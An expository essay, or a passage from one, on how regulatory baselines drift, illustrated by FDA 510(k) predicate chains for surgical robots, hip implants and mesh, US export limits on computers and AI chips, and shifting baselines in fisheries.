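Cumulative change along a chain of clearances is called predicate creep. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Left to Their Own Devices*. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tests for illicit drugs. The kit became the predicate for software, cleared in 2005, that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. The software then became the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a cancer began. Their common feature is a computer program that compares a sample with a database.

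The da Vinci Si, a robot made by Intuitive Surgical whose arms a surgeon controls during keyhole surgery, has a far larger ancestry. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced its predicates through FDA's public records. The public summaries give few details about the designs, so they compared product codes, which FDA uses to group devices with the same intended use and technological characteristics. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, so a change of code between the two is a sign that something significant may have changed.

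They found 50 different devices with 15 product codes. Clearances in this family often cite several predicates with overlapping ancestries, so devices appear as predicates 2,618 times in the complete map. The table below gives some of the stages. The network branches, so a device isn't always the predicate of the one in the next row.

| Cleared | Device | FDA product category |
|---|---|---|
| June 1981 | CCS100, which destroys tissue by freezing | Cryosurgical unit |
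| November 1993 | AESOP, an automated positioner for endoscopes | General laparoscope |
| July 1997 | Intuitive's Monarch Laparoscopic Manipulator | General laparoscope |
| July 2000 | Intuitive's endoscopic instruments and control system | Computer-controlled surgical instrument |
| July 2001 | Intuitive's ultrasonic shears | Computer-controlled and ultrasonic surgical instrument |
| April 2005 | A da Vinci system with endoscopic instruments | Gynaecologic laparoscope |
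| December 2006 | Da Vinci S | Computer-controlled surgical instrument |
| February 2009 | Da Vinci Si | Computer-controlled surgical instrument |

In one branch, freezing devices served as predicates for devices that cut or seal tissue using electrical or microwave energy, and those served as predicates for Intuitive's computer-controlled instruments. The network also includes a surgical sponge, because the 1997 manipulator came with customised versions of basic surgical tools.

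Lefkovich and Rothenberg conclude that predicate creep occurred, and that the biggest jumps came from combining several well-understood devices into a new kind of device. They describe the da Vinci Si as a particularly large leap because it joins functions that had developed in separate branches, but their table suggests that the main change came earlier. The category for computer-controlled surgical instruments first appears in July 2000, and the Si has the same code as the da Vinci S before it. FDA's broader description for that code is "endoscope and accessories", which suggests an imaging device, although the robot performs operations.

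Product codes are a rough measure. One pair of forceps in the network has the code for a balloon-inflation syringe, which looks like a clerical error. Lefkovich and Rothenberg didn't establish whether FDA or the manufacturers assigned the codes, or whether some codes changed for administrative reasons. They also didn't test whether the creep made the robot dangerous. FDA ranks recalls from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, and the 24 recalls listed for the Si are all Class II.

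Their study also raises the possibility that a company could get "step" devices cleared mainly to use them as predicates for a more ambitious product. In the worked example at the start, four firms moved the baseline from 100 to 120 without coordinating, but a single device company could plan all four steps. Lefkovich and Rothenberg don't show that any company has done this deliberately, but they found that most of the leaps in their network relied on several step devices.

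### Metal-on-metal hips and vaginal mesh

In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which metal rubs against metal, without a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the hip socket. Some of these earlier devices were no longer in use because they had performed poorly.

Two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace the implant unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients needed a further operation within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. According to the Australian regulator, the TGA, the implant left the Australian market in December 2009 and was recalled worldwide in August 2010.

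The flaw seems to have come from a combination of features rather than from slow drift across the device's 95 ancestors. Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain that the ASR XL combined three characteristics from different predicates. That combination had no precedent, so a careful reviewer could have asked for a trial of it at the final step, however many ancestors the device had. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the high failure rate was evident in the Australian registry after nine months.

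FDA cleared vaginal mesh by comparison with a mesh used elsewhere in the body. Surgeons have used Mersilene, a polyester mesh, to repair hernias since 1954. In 1996, FDA cleared the ProteGen Sling for use in the pelvis with Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene there. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues found 61 devices whose clearances ultimately relied on these two products. None had clinical trial evidence when it was cleared. For the products that later had a randomised trial, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case after 14 years.

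By 2011 the FDA had concluded that complications from mesh were more common than expected. According to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*, the agency's review also found that mesh was no better than conventional surgery at improving quality of life or treating prolapse symptoms. In 2012 the FDA issued 119 orders requiring manufacturers to study devices that were already on sale. Manufacturers responded to 79 of the orders by stopping sales of the device, and to another 26 by changing its stated use so that the order no longer applied. Only seven studies were recruiting patients when Heneghan and colleagues checked in March 2017, and none had reported outcomes.

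Researchers selected the hip and mesh failures after the harm was known, so these cases can't show how often chains of comparison lead to harmful devices. Even the mesh family had mixed results. It includes slings for stress incontinence, and Heneghan and colleagues accept that there is evidence for the safety and effectiveness of slings placed under the middle of the urethra. Ancestry alone therefore doesn't determine whether a device is safe, and FDA and surgeons lacked the trials they needed to identify the safe descendants.

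### Predicates with a history of recalls

A defect in one device can pass to later devices that copy its design. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* warns of this, since nobody had properly assessed the safety of most of the predicates. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, looked for the pattern across the whole 510(k) system. They studied 156 devices that had Class I recalls, which indicate a high probability of serious harm or death, between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1 percent had used predicates that also had Class I recalls. Manufacturers later used 48.1 percent of the recalled devices as predicates for new ones.

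The sample behind the 44.1 percent figure contains only devices that failed. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices in general have recalled predicates. Kadakia and colleagues conclude that devices with recalled predicates have a substantially higher risk of a Class I recall.

One explanation for why recalls cluster in families is that a device can inherit a flaw from its predicate. Another is that some types of device, such as life-support equipment, are dangerous when they fail and likely to have predicates of the same type. Recalls would then cluster even if no defect passed from one device to the next. Either way, a recalled predicate is a useful warning for a reviewer.

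### AI-enabled devices

Most software that uses AI to read scans or monitor patients takes the same route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 such devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 96.7 percent went through 510(k). Only six reported a randomised trial.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the predicates of the 155 AI devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. These devices had 141 different main predicates, of which 91 also used AI and 50 did not. FDA had also cleared all but four of the predicates through 510(k). It had authorized the other four through De Novo, a route for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate.

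Fourteen of the predicates were each used to clear more than one device in 2024, a median of 1.4 years after their own clearance. At that pace, a chain could pass through seven generations in a decade, although these predicates may be newer than most. The networks are simpler than the robot's, since 81 percent of the devices relied on only one predicate each.

Evidence of harm is limited. Optometry Times (2025) describes a study of 950 AI-enabled devices in which 43.4 percent of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The researchers suspect that a lack of testing on patients is the cause. But many AI devices are recent and have had less time for later recalls, so some of the difference may reflect their age. Clearance is also little evidence that two current products agree with each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision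 Rules*, a review of AI tools that assess deposits in heart arteries, emphasises that clearance establishes equivalence to a predicate, not clinical benefit.

### Shapiro's defence

Shapiro, a Washington lawyer, argues that substantial equivalence is the right test for most devices. FDA reviews every new device and can ask for laboratory or clinical data wherever a difference matters. Most devices carry moderate risk, and putting thousands of them a year through premarket approval would be impractical. The technology improves step by step because manufacturers can build on recent products. He thinks permanently tying comparisons to devices from 1976 would have prevented this. He considers the use of 510(k) for class III devices such as metal-on-metal hips a transitional problem that has no bearing on how well the route works for the lower classes.

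Recall statistics support him more than critics sometimes admit. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, or 71 percent, involved devices cleared through 510(k). That is below the route's share of all reviewed devices, which is about 98 percent. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall, of those cleared through 510(k). Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* and found that 6.2 percent had a recall and only 0.3 percent a Class I recall.

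Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so these numbers don't show that comparison is as good as a clinical trial. A fair test would compare similar devices that took different routes to market. Recalls also miss some failures. When mesh manufacturers responded to FDA's orders by ending sales, patients still had the implants, but a study that counts only recalls could miss those products.

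The claim about review at each step is weaker. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of the ancestry of surgical robots, which found that only 7.3 percent of clearances provided clinical data and 27.9 percent included no supporting data. FDA may hold evidence that it hasn't published, but Heneghan and colleagues found no trials behind 61 meshes, which suggests that FDA often didn't use its power to ask for them. Mesh is also a harder case for Shapiro than the hip, because until 2016 FDA treated it as class II, the moderate-risk group for which he considers the route well suited.

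It is still unclear whether longer chains lead to more harm. The hip, mesh and robot studies each begin with one product or family, so they can't compare long chains with short ones. The closest statistical evidence concerns the number of predicates a device cites, not the number of generations behind it. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to the University of Minnesota's summary, devices with multiple predicates were more likely to be recalled, perhaps because combinations of familiar parts can behave in unexpected ways. The study was exploratory, and complex devices may both need more predicates and fail more often. Still, the history of the ASR XL fits this result better than it fits a slow decline from one device to the next.

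### Attempts to repair the system

The most radical proposal was to drop the substantial equivalence test. According to Shapiro, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that FDA had asked for advice, recommended this in 2011 because it had concluded that the test can't ensure that devices are safe and effective. FDA kept the test and has tried narrower changes.

One option is to take a type of device out of the 510(k) route. FDA moved mesh for prolapse repair into class III in January 2016, which required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. In April 2019, 23 years after the ProteGen clearance, it ordered them to stop selling the remaining products in the United States. The BMJ reported that the manufacturers couldn't show that mesh worked better than surgery using the patient's own tissue, or that it was comparably safe. This comparison is much closer to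 a counterfactual test, since many of the patients would otherwise have had that surgery.

Metal-on-metal hips were already in class III, and Congress had told FDA in 1990 to set a schedule for moving such devices to premarket approval. Between 2003 and 2007, FDA still cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k). When Shapiro wrote in 2014, about two dozen device types, including these hips, could still go through 510(k). FDA required premarket approval for the hips in 2016.

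FDA has also stopped accepting split predicates, where a manufacturer cites one device for the intended use and another for the technology. But a manufacturer can still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use, and most of the leaps Lefkovich and Rothenberg identified came about that way.

In November 2018, the FDA announced that it wanted manufacturers to rely on newer predicates. It considered publishing the names of devices cleared by comparison with older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. This would have made the baseline move faster, which helps if each generation is better than the last, but a recent predicate also has a shorter safety record. After public comments, the FDA accepted that age was a poor guide by itself. An old implant may have years of safety evidence, while recent software is more likely to have up-to-date protection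 against hacking.

The draft guidance of September 2023 therefore recommends choosing predicates by their record. FDA advises manufacturers to prefer a predicate that

- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods,
- has continued to perform safely in use,
- has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and
- has had no design-related recall.

The manufacturer of an infusion pump, for example, would search FDA's databases for reported injuries and malfunctions. If many reports described battery failures that caused serious injuries, the manufacturer should look for another predicate. This search adds evidence from use in patients to a comparison that otherwise depends largely on what was known at clearance, and could keep a known defect from carrying over to the next device.

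The advice is voluntary, however, and would remain so in a final version. A manufacturer with no better predicate can use a flawed one and explain how the new device deals with the problem. All four recommendations concern the chosen predicate, so they don't address how much a device differs from its last ancestor with good clinical evidence. Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose a public map of predicates and product codes, which would help with this. FDA could ask for more evidence, such as a small clinical trial, when a new device differs sharply from its closest predicate, and add no requirements for ordinary small changes.

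## Export limits on computers and AI chips

Refusing to export a computer achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one from another country. American law has a formal test for this, called foreign availability, and its wording blocks several ways a baseline ratchet can develop. But when presidents raised the limits on computer exports between 1996 and 2006, they relied on a looser idea of availability that counted American firms' own products.

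### The foreign-availability test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, runs the test under its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. These rules cover only items that the United States controls for national security, so the government can still refuse a sale for foreign policy reasons.

Any company or other party may ask BIS at any time to assess whether a control should go. An exporter whose licence BIS has refused has 90 days to ask for an assessment of that particular sale. Committees of technical advisers can certify that an item is available, and the Secretary of Commerce can start an assessment unprompted. Whoever starts it, the evidence has to show four things:

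1. The item is available in fact, because the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
2. It comes from a non-US source.
3. The quantity is sufficient to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs.
4. The quality is comparable in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that was a reason for the control.

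The person making the claim should also report how much the foreign item relies on American technology and the value of any controlled American parts in it.

The Secretary has four months to decide a company's claim. If all four conditions hold, the Secretary usually removes the licence requirement or approves the sale. The President can override this for six months, and for up to 12 more if negotiations are going well. Under eCFR's *§ 768.7 Procedures*, the government must use that time to negotiate with the supplier's government. If the talks fail to end the foreign supply, BIS must lift the control. The duty to negotiate follows from a finding in the 1979 export law, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), that the United States should try to eliminate foreign availability through negotiation whenever possible. Congress therefore treated the baseline as something the government should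 try to lower.

The rules also prevent exporters from using the same foreign supply to justify repeated sales. Suppose a foreign firm can supply a country's military with 50 machines, and an American exporter gets permission to sell 50 for that reason. Without further limits, the exporter could apply to sell another 50, and so on until the control had no effect. Under BIS rules, an approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application, and the Secretary may not approve a sale that would itself make the control ineffective. Machines that American firms have already exported should not count as foreign supply either, since the source must be non-US. If the foreign supply later ends, BIS can recommend restoring the control, according to the eCFR.

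In August 2018, Congress repealed the section of the 1979 law on which the test's rules were based, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The rules were still in the federal code in June 2026, and their list of controlled countries included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are all NATO members.

### Ten years of rising limits

For most of this period the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while the rules essentially prohibited sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya. The main disputes concerned tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

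The table shows the performance above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Most of the later figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
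| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

McLoughlin and Fergusson mention the 20,000 figure only as the starting level for the August 2000 increase. Military buyers initially had a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which rose to 6,500 in January 2000. The government dropped the separate military limit later that year.

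The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Some increase was unavoidable. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so if the limit had stayed at 7,000, BIS would have had to license ordinary office computers. That shows the 1996 limit would have been too low by 2004, but not that 190,000 was right in 2002. Congress asked its audit agency, GAO, to examine the evidence for the increases.

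### The Stanford study

The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), which Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and beyond control, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997.

They considered six things that affect whether a government can keep track of a computer: its power, its size, its price, how easily an owner can upgrade it, how many units the manufacturer sells, and whether it sells them directly or through dealers. They argued that control over a model would fail once the model had been on open sale for two years. By then owners would be replacing their machines, and the manufacturer might not know where the old ones had gone.

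This argument comes close to describing a ratchet. Two years after a computer is cleared for open sale, its wide distribution becomes a reason to raise the limit. The study's conclusions were about American products, so they would not have met the legal requirement for a non-US source.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no data or analysis behind the claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The Stanford researchers assumed that some machines would leak to countries of concern and that the cost of preventing this had become intolerable, but they didn't estimate that cost. The threshold for too many units to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

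Goodman and his colleagues had also agreed to assess how countries of concern could use such computers militarily. They didn't, because the US government had not systematically collected the necessary data, and they recommended that it start. The administration raised the limits without waiting for the data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials also couldn't explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to the study, machines twice as powerful were already beyond control.

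GAO then checked foreign availability itself, using the legal description of the term. It found three Japanese firms that competed with American manufacturers worldwide, but two had made no sales to tier 3 countries and the third didn't provide usable figures. A German firm had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold a system outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones. Tier 3 countries built some computers themselves, but US officials believed that China's ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, India's at about 2,000 and Russia's no faster than India's. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

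The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and too narrow for a globalised market. It thought the relevant question was whether a buyer could get the machine at all. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a control works today, but the answer depends partly on which exports the government has already allowed. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress a few months earlier that effective controls should be set above the level of foreign availability.

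The new limits greatly reduced licensing. GAO reports that Commerce approved 395 export licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is difficult in China without access to intelligence. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### A limit based on a computer not yet on sale

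In July 1999 the Clinton administration proposed the next increase. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) traced the new civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS to a computer with eight Intel processors that the industry expected to sell from mid-2000. Intel estimated that machine's performance at 12,251 MTOPS. The military limit of 6,500 was close to the 6,250 that Intel expected from a four-processor version. So the baseline included products that American companies had not yet released.

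The President's report to Congress accepted that computers at every level had significant military uses and said the government was raising the limits only because the machines were too widely available to control. It did not define "widely available". The Defense Department told GAO that manufacturers would produce these systems in the millions, but the industry study it used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 with eight. The report also suggested that owners could add processors without help, but three of the largest sellers of eight-processor machines said customers had to come back to the company to have the processor modified first.

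The foreign competitors in the report were German and Japanese firms whose governments also restricted exports. GAO found that the growing supply came largely from American manufacturers' exports, which were mostly unrestricted, and that foreign suppliers were not a critical factor in the decision.

The machines between the old and new limits were useful to armed forces. According to the government's own research, computers of 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS could model the sea floor in shallow water for submarine design. The President's report discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry but didn't assess how the United States would be affected if tier 3 countries had these machines.

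### Ten companies and one server

The evidence for the January 2002 increase was weaker still. The Bush administration raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because, it said, servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. It listed ten companies in the United States, Europe and Japan that would make them. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that, by May, only the American company Unisys was producing one. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine.

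The forecast had come from the industry. A coalition of American computer companies, co-chaired by a Unisys executive, had written to Commerce in August 2001 asking for a higher limit. Commerce officials told GAO they did no foreign-availability study because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials later said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

Demand from tier 3 was small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The licence requirement therefore blocked very few sales, but it let the government attach conditions, such as where a computer had to stay and what the buyer could use it for.

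Other countries' export limits also make it hard to see the increase as a response to foreign competition. At the time, the United States coordinated controls with 32 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose limit was 28,000 MTOPS. The administration raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS on its own, which gave American exporters an advantage over foreign competitors. Commerce objected that most Wassenaar members wanted to abolish controls on computer hardware and that the United States had been the holdout. Even if that was true, allies' willingness to drop a control isn't evidence that their companies were already selling 190,000-MTOPS machines to China.

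### The change of unit in 2006

In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, a unit that counts trillions of calculations per second and adjusts for the type of processor. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) accepted the new unit because a panel GAO had recommended had agreed to the change. But officials couldn't document why they had chosen a limit of 0.75 over the others they considered.

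To judge availability, officials relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on figures reported by their owners or manufacturers. The Commerce Department defended the list as reliable and widely used, and said the Defense Department had checked it against tests of comparable machines. Commerce also said that 305 of the 500 systems on the latest list were in the United States. The ranking was therefore at best indirect evidence of what China or Russia could buy elsewhere.

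The new limit used a different unit, which made it difficult to see how much the limit had moved, so GAO checked how the new limit would treat computers licensed under the old one. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers above the old limit, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could be exported without a licence or conditions. Defense replied that computers last only three to six years and that many of those exported were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still help another country's military.

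### How much of the availability was American

Complete computers from foreign manufacturers explain little of the rise, at least up to 2002, and American machines on open sale explain more. GAO counted 4,092 approved exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. These machines were part of the "wide availability" that officials cited when they proposed higher limits, so this is a case of self-caused drift.

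Ordinary processors are harder to classify. Intel and its competitors would have made faster chips for American customers whatever the export rules, and by late 1999 a single Motorola or AMD processor exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. That progress was outside drift, but the chips' arrival in tier 3 countries depended partly on American permissions. The rules then let companies ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and generally didn't control the other parts needed to build four- and eight-processor computers. Even China's and India's home-built supercomputers used American technology.

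A strict ban might not have kept these chips out. American companies sold most of their powerful computers to countries where no licence was required, and foreign officials told GAO they didn't enforce American rules on reselling them. The number that would have reached China through dealers is unknown, as is the true size of the self-caused share. But GAO's figures suggest the share was large in 1998, when China's own machines ran at about a third of the 7,000 MTOPS limit for computers that American firms could sell there without a licence.

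The best argument for the higher limits is clustering, which means linking many small computers to work on one problem. If a country can link 50 uncontrolled machines, a limit on each machine doesn't restrict their combined computing power. The State Department told GAO that clusters could do the same work as a controlled computer in the vast majority of applications, and that American nuclear laboratories were moving to them too. GAO had concluded in 2000 that clustering made controls on individual machines ineffective.

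Officials in the Defense Department disagreed about whether countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS. The offices for science and for technology security thought they could, but the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they still faced serious obstacles. A department study in October 2001 concluded that clusters didn't match the overall performance of a single machine. Without the manufacturer's software, cluster operators have to do much of the work by hand, and the results are less reliable. A higher limit lets buyers avoid these problems, so it helps even a country that can build clusters.

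How much military advantage is lost by raising the limit as the market advances depends on the military use. An American lead in computing can survive if both sides get faster machines, so a limit that follows the market may protect it. But a nuclear weapons designer needs enough computing power for a particular calculation, and that amount doesn't rise when American office computers get faster. A 2001 study by the US nuclear weapons agency, cited by GAO, concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers. The State Department answered that designers could do most of this work on uncontrolled computers if they accepted slightly longer waits.

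### The checks that Congress added in 1997

Congress was worried about the 1996 limits well before the later increases. In November 1997 it passed a law with three main checks. Counsel Stack reproduces the law's amended text.

- An exporter had to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the arms control agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.
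- A president who wanted to raise that notification level had to send Congress a report on foreign availability, all potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.
- The new level could take effect only after a waiting period. This was originally six months, and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000.

Notification gave officials a chance to use intelligence that exporters didn't have. But most sales went ahead without a licence. Of the 4,092 exports mentioned above, GAO found that 141, or 3.4 percent, needed one because the buyer or the use might be sensitive. The law also required officials to visit every exported computer above the level, and by early 2002 they had yet to make more than 700 visits in China.

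The waiting period did little to slow the increases. In July 1999 the civilian licence limit rose to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, and only the notification level and the military limit had to wait until January. In February 2000 the administration announced another increase, which took effect on 14 August. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Congress received notice of another increase 16 days later. The limit had not changed between January 1996 and the passage of the 1997 law, but it rose five times in the 30 months from July 1999.

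The reports didn't prevent new limits either, because a president didn't need Congress to approve the reports. GAO repeatedly found that they omitted the required analysis, but the new limits still took effect. Congress also ordered annual assessments of the cumulative effect of exporting military technology. These could have addressed the main weakness of a moving baseline, which is that nobody adds up the effects of the steps, but the Defense Department had not completed the assessments by 2002.

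The 1997 law made it easy to raise the limit but hard to abolish the computer controls, which its critics disliked. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the law required it. That December the United States told its Wassenaar partners that it couldn't support abolishing the MTOPS limit, partly for the same reason. An attempt in the House of Representatives to repeal the checks failed in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

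### Nvidia's chips for China

People have made the same argument again about AI chips. After the United States tightened its export limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. To stay within the limits, the chip had much less computing power than Nvidia's leading products. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences.

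President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that he would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. Among other conditions, a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it sells to customers in the United States.

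Supporters of the sales argued that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, already offered a substitute. They said that if American firms stayed out, Huawei would take the market and use the money to improve its chips, and Chinese developers would stop writing software for American ones. This foreign-availability argument is stronger than the one presidents had for computers in 1999, because Huawei is outside American control.

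The argument that Huawei's chips can replace American ones is strongest on quality and weakest on quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Chinese companies want a million, Huawei could supply at most a fifth of them. The shortfall matters because AI developers link thousands of chips to train a model, so each extra chip adds computing power. Under the legal test, an exporter would have to show that the foreign supply was sufficient in quantity as well as comparable in quality.

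The H200 decision also involved a comparison with Nvidia's own newer chips. If China may always buy chips one generation behind those sold to American customers, the limit rises whenever Nvidia releases a new generation, even if Huawei makes no progress. The quantity condition also allows sales to China to rise with sales in the United States.

### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed that the Commerce Department use a different baseline. Under his "rolling technical threshold", American firms could sell China only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese companies can make at scale. A second limit would hold China's total AI computing power to about 10 percent of America's.

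Suppose China's best mass-produced chip scores 100 and "slightly better" means 10 percent. American firms could sell a chip that scores 110, but they could sell one at 121 only after Chinese factories had reached 110 themselves. If the rule counted every chip on the Chinese market, including imports, the first sale at 110 would immediately permit a second at 121. Moolenaar's threshold avoids this because American exports don't raise the baseline directly. But Chinese factories use foreign equipment, so permission to export better equipment could still raise the baseline indirectly by helping them make better chips.

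The limit on total computing power restricts quantity, which a limit on each chip can't, but it still lets China's capacity grow as American capacity grows. If the United States has 1,000 units of computing power, China may have 100, and if American capacity doubles, China may have 200. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a lead, but it offers less protection against a danger that depends on a fixed amount of computing, such as training a model that can help design a particular weapon.

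Exporters can object that a chip only slightly better than Huawei's may not sell, especially if the Chinese government is pressing companies to buy Chinese products. They would also have to keep designing special versions for one market as the threshold moved. And if Chinese factories could fill the 10 percent allowance by themselves, the cap would amount to a ban on exports.

People who want tighter controls can object that, as long as Huawei can't make enough chips, even a permitted American chip that only matches Huawei's gives China computing power it wouldn't otherwise have. They can also object that tying the threshold to Chinese progress requires the United States to sell better chips just as China is catching up, although the earlier chips may still be useful for military work.

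Whichever side is right, someone has to estimate what Chinese factories can make at scale, and exporters would gain from a high estimate. In 2001 officials accepted the industry's forecast without an independent study. By the following May, nine of the ten companies the officials had named were not making the server.

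## Environmental baselines that absorb earlier damage

The government had published the old limits on computer exports, so nobody in that dispute had to guess what they were. The earlier state of a river or a fishing ground is often much harder to recover, because the people who saw it may be dead and perhaps nobody took measurements. Environmental researchers call this loss of reference a shifting or creeping baseline. The same terms can describe a different problem, where everyone remembers the earlier state but a rule requires officials to start from today's conditions. Historical research can correct a faulty memory, but it does little about the second problem, because the official who applies the rule may already know the history.

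### How people forget what a place was like

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the first problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page 1995 essay. According to Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, he argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judges the health of the sea by what it has observed itself, and so leaves out earlier losses. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 20 percent during each of three successive careers. The third scientist sees a loss of 20 percent, but the stock has fallen by almost half since the first one started work.

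Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, extend the idea from scientists to the public. They attribute the change in what people accept as normal to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. They also suggest that as accepted standards fall, the environment degrades further and the next generation grows up with worse conditions, which lowers standards again.

In a study published in 2005, researchers looked for this pattern among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. When asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers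 had on theirs.

A later survey, *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, found a smaller difference. Novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. For seabed invertebrates, such as starfish and sponges, the averages were 0.6, 3.1 and 3.9. Every veteran named at least one seabed species that had declined, but 46 percent of novices said none had. Experience explained only about 17 percent of the variation in how many species fishers listed.

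These counts are weaker evidence of forgetting than they look. A fisher with 40 years' experience has had more time to watch species disappear than one who started five years ago, and would probably list more of them even if both knew the full history. The grouper figures mainly show that there used to be more grouper. Few of the young fishers in the Gulf of California realized that large species had ever been common there, which does point to a shifted baseline.

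Alleway and colleagues similarly write that studies have shown that people's reference points vary and that ecosystems change, but that there is little empirical evidence on why whole groups shift their reference points without noticing. They also cite work in which shifting baseline syndrome had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change. Soga and Gaston call the understanding of the syndrome incomplete.

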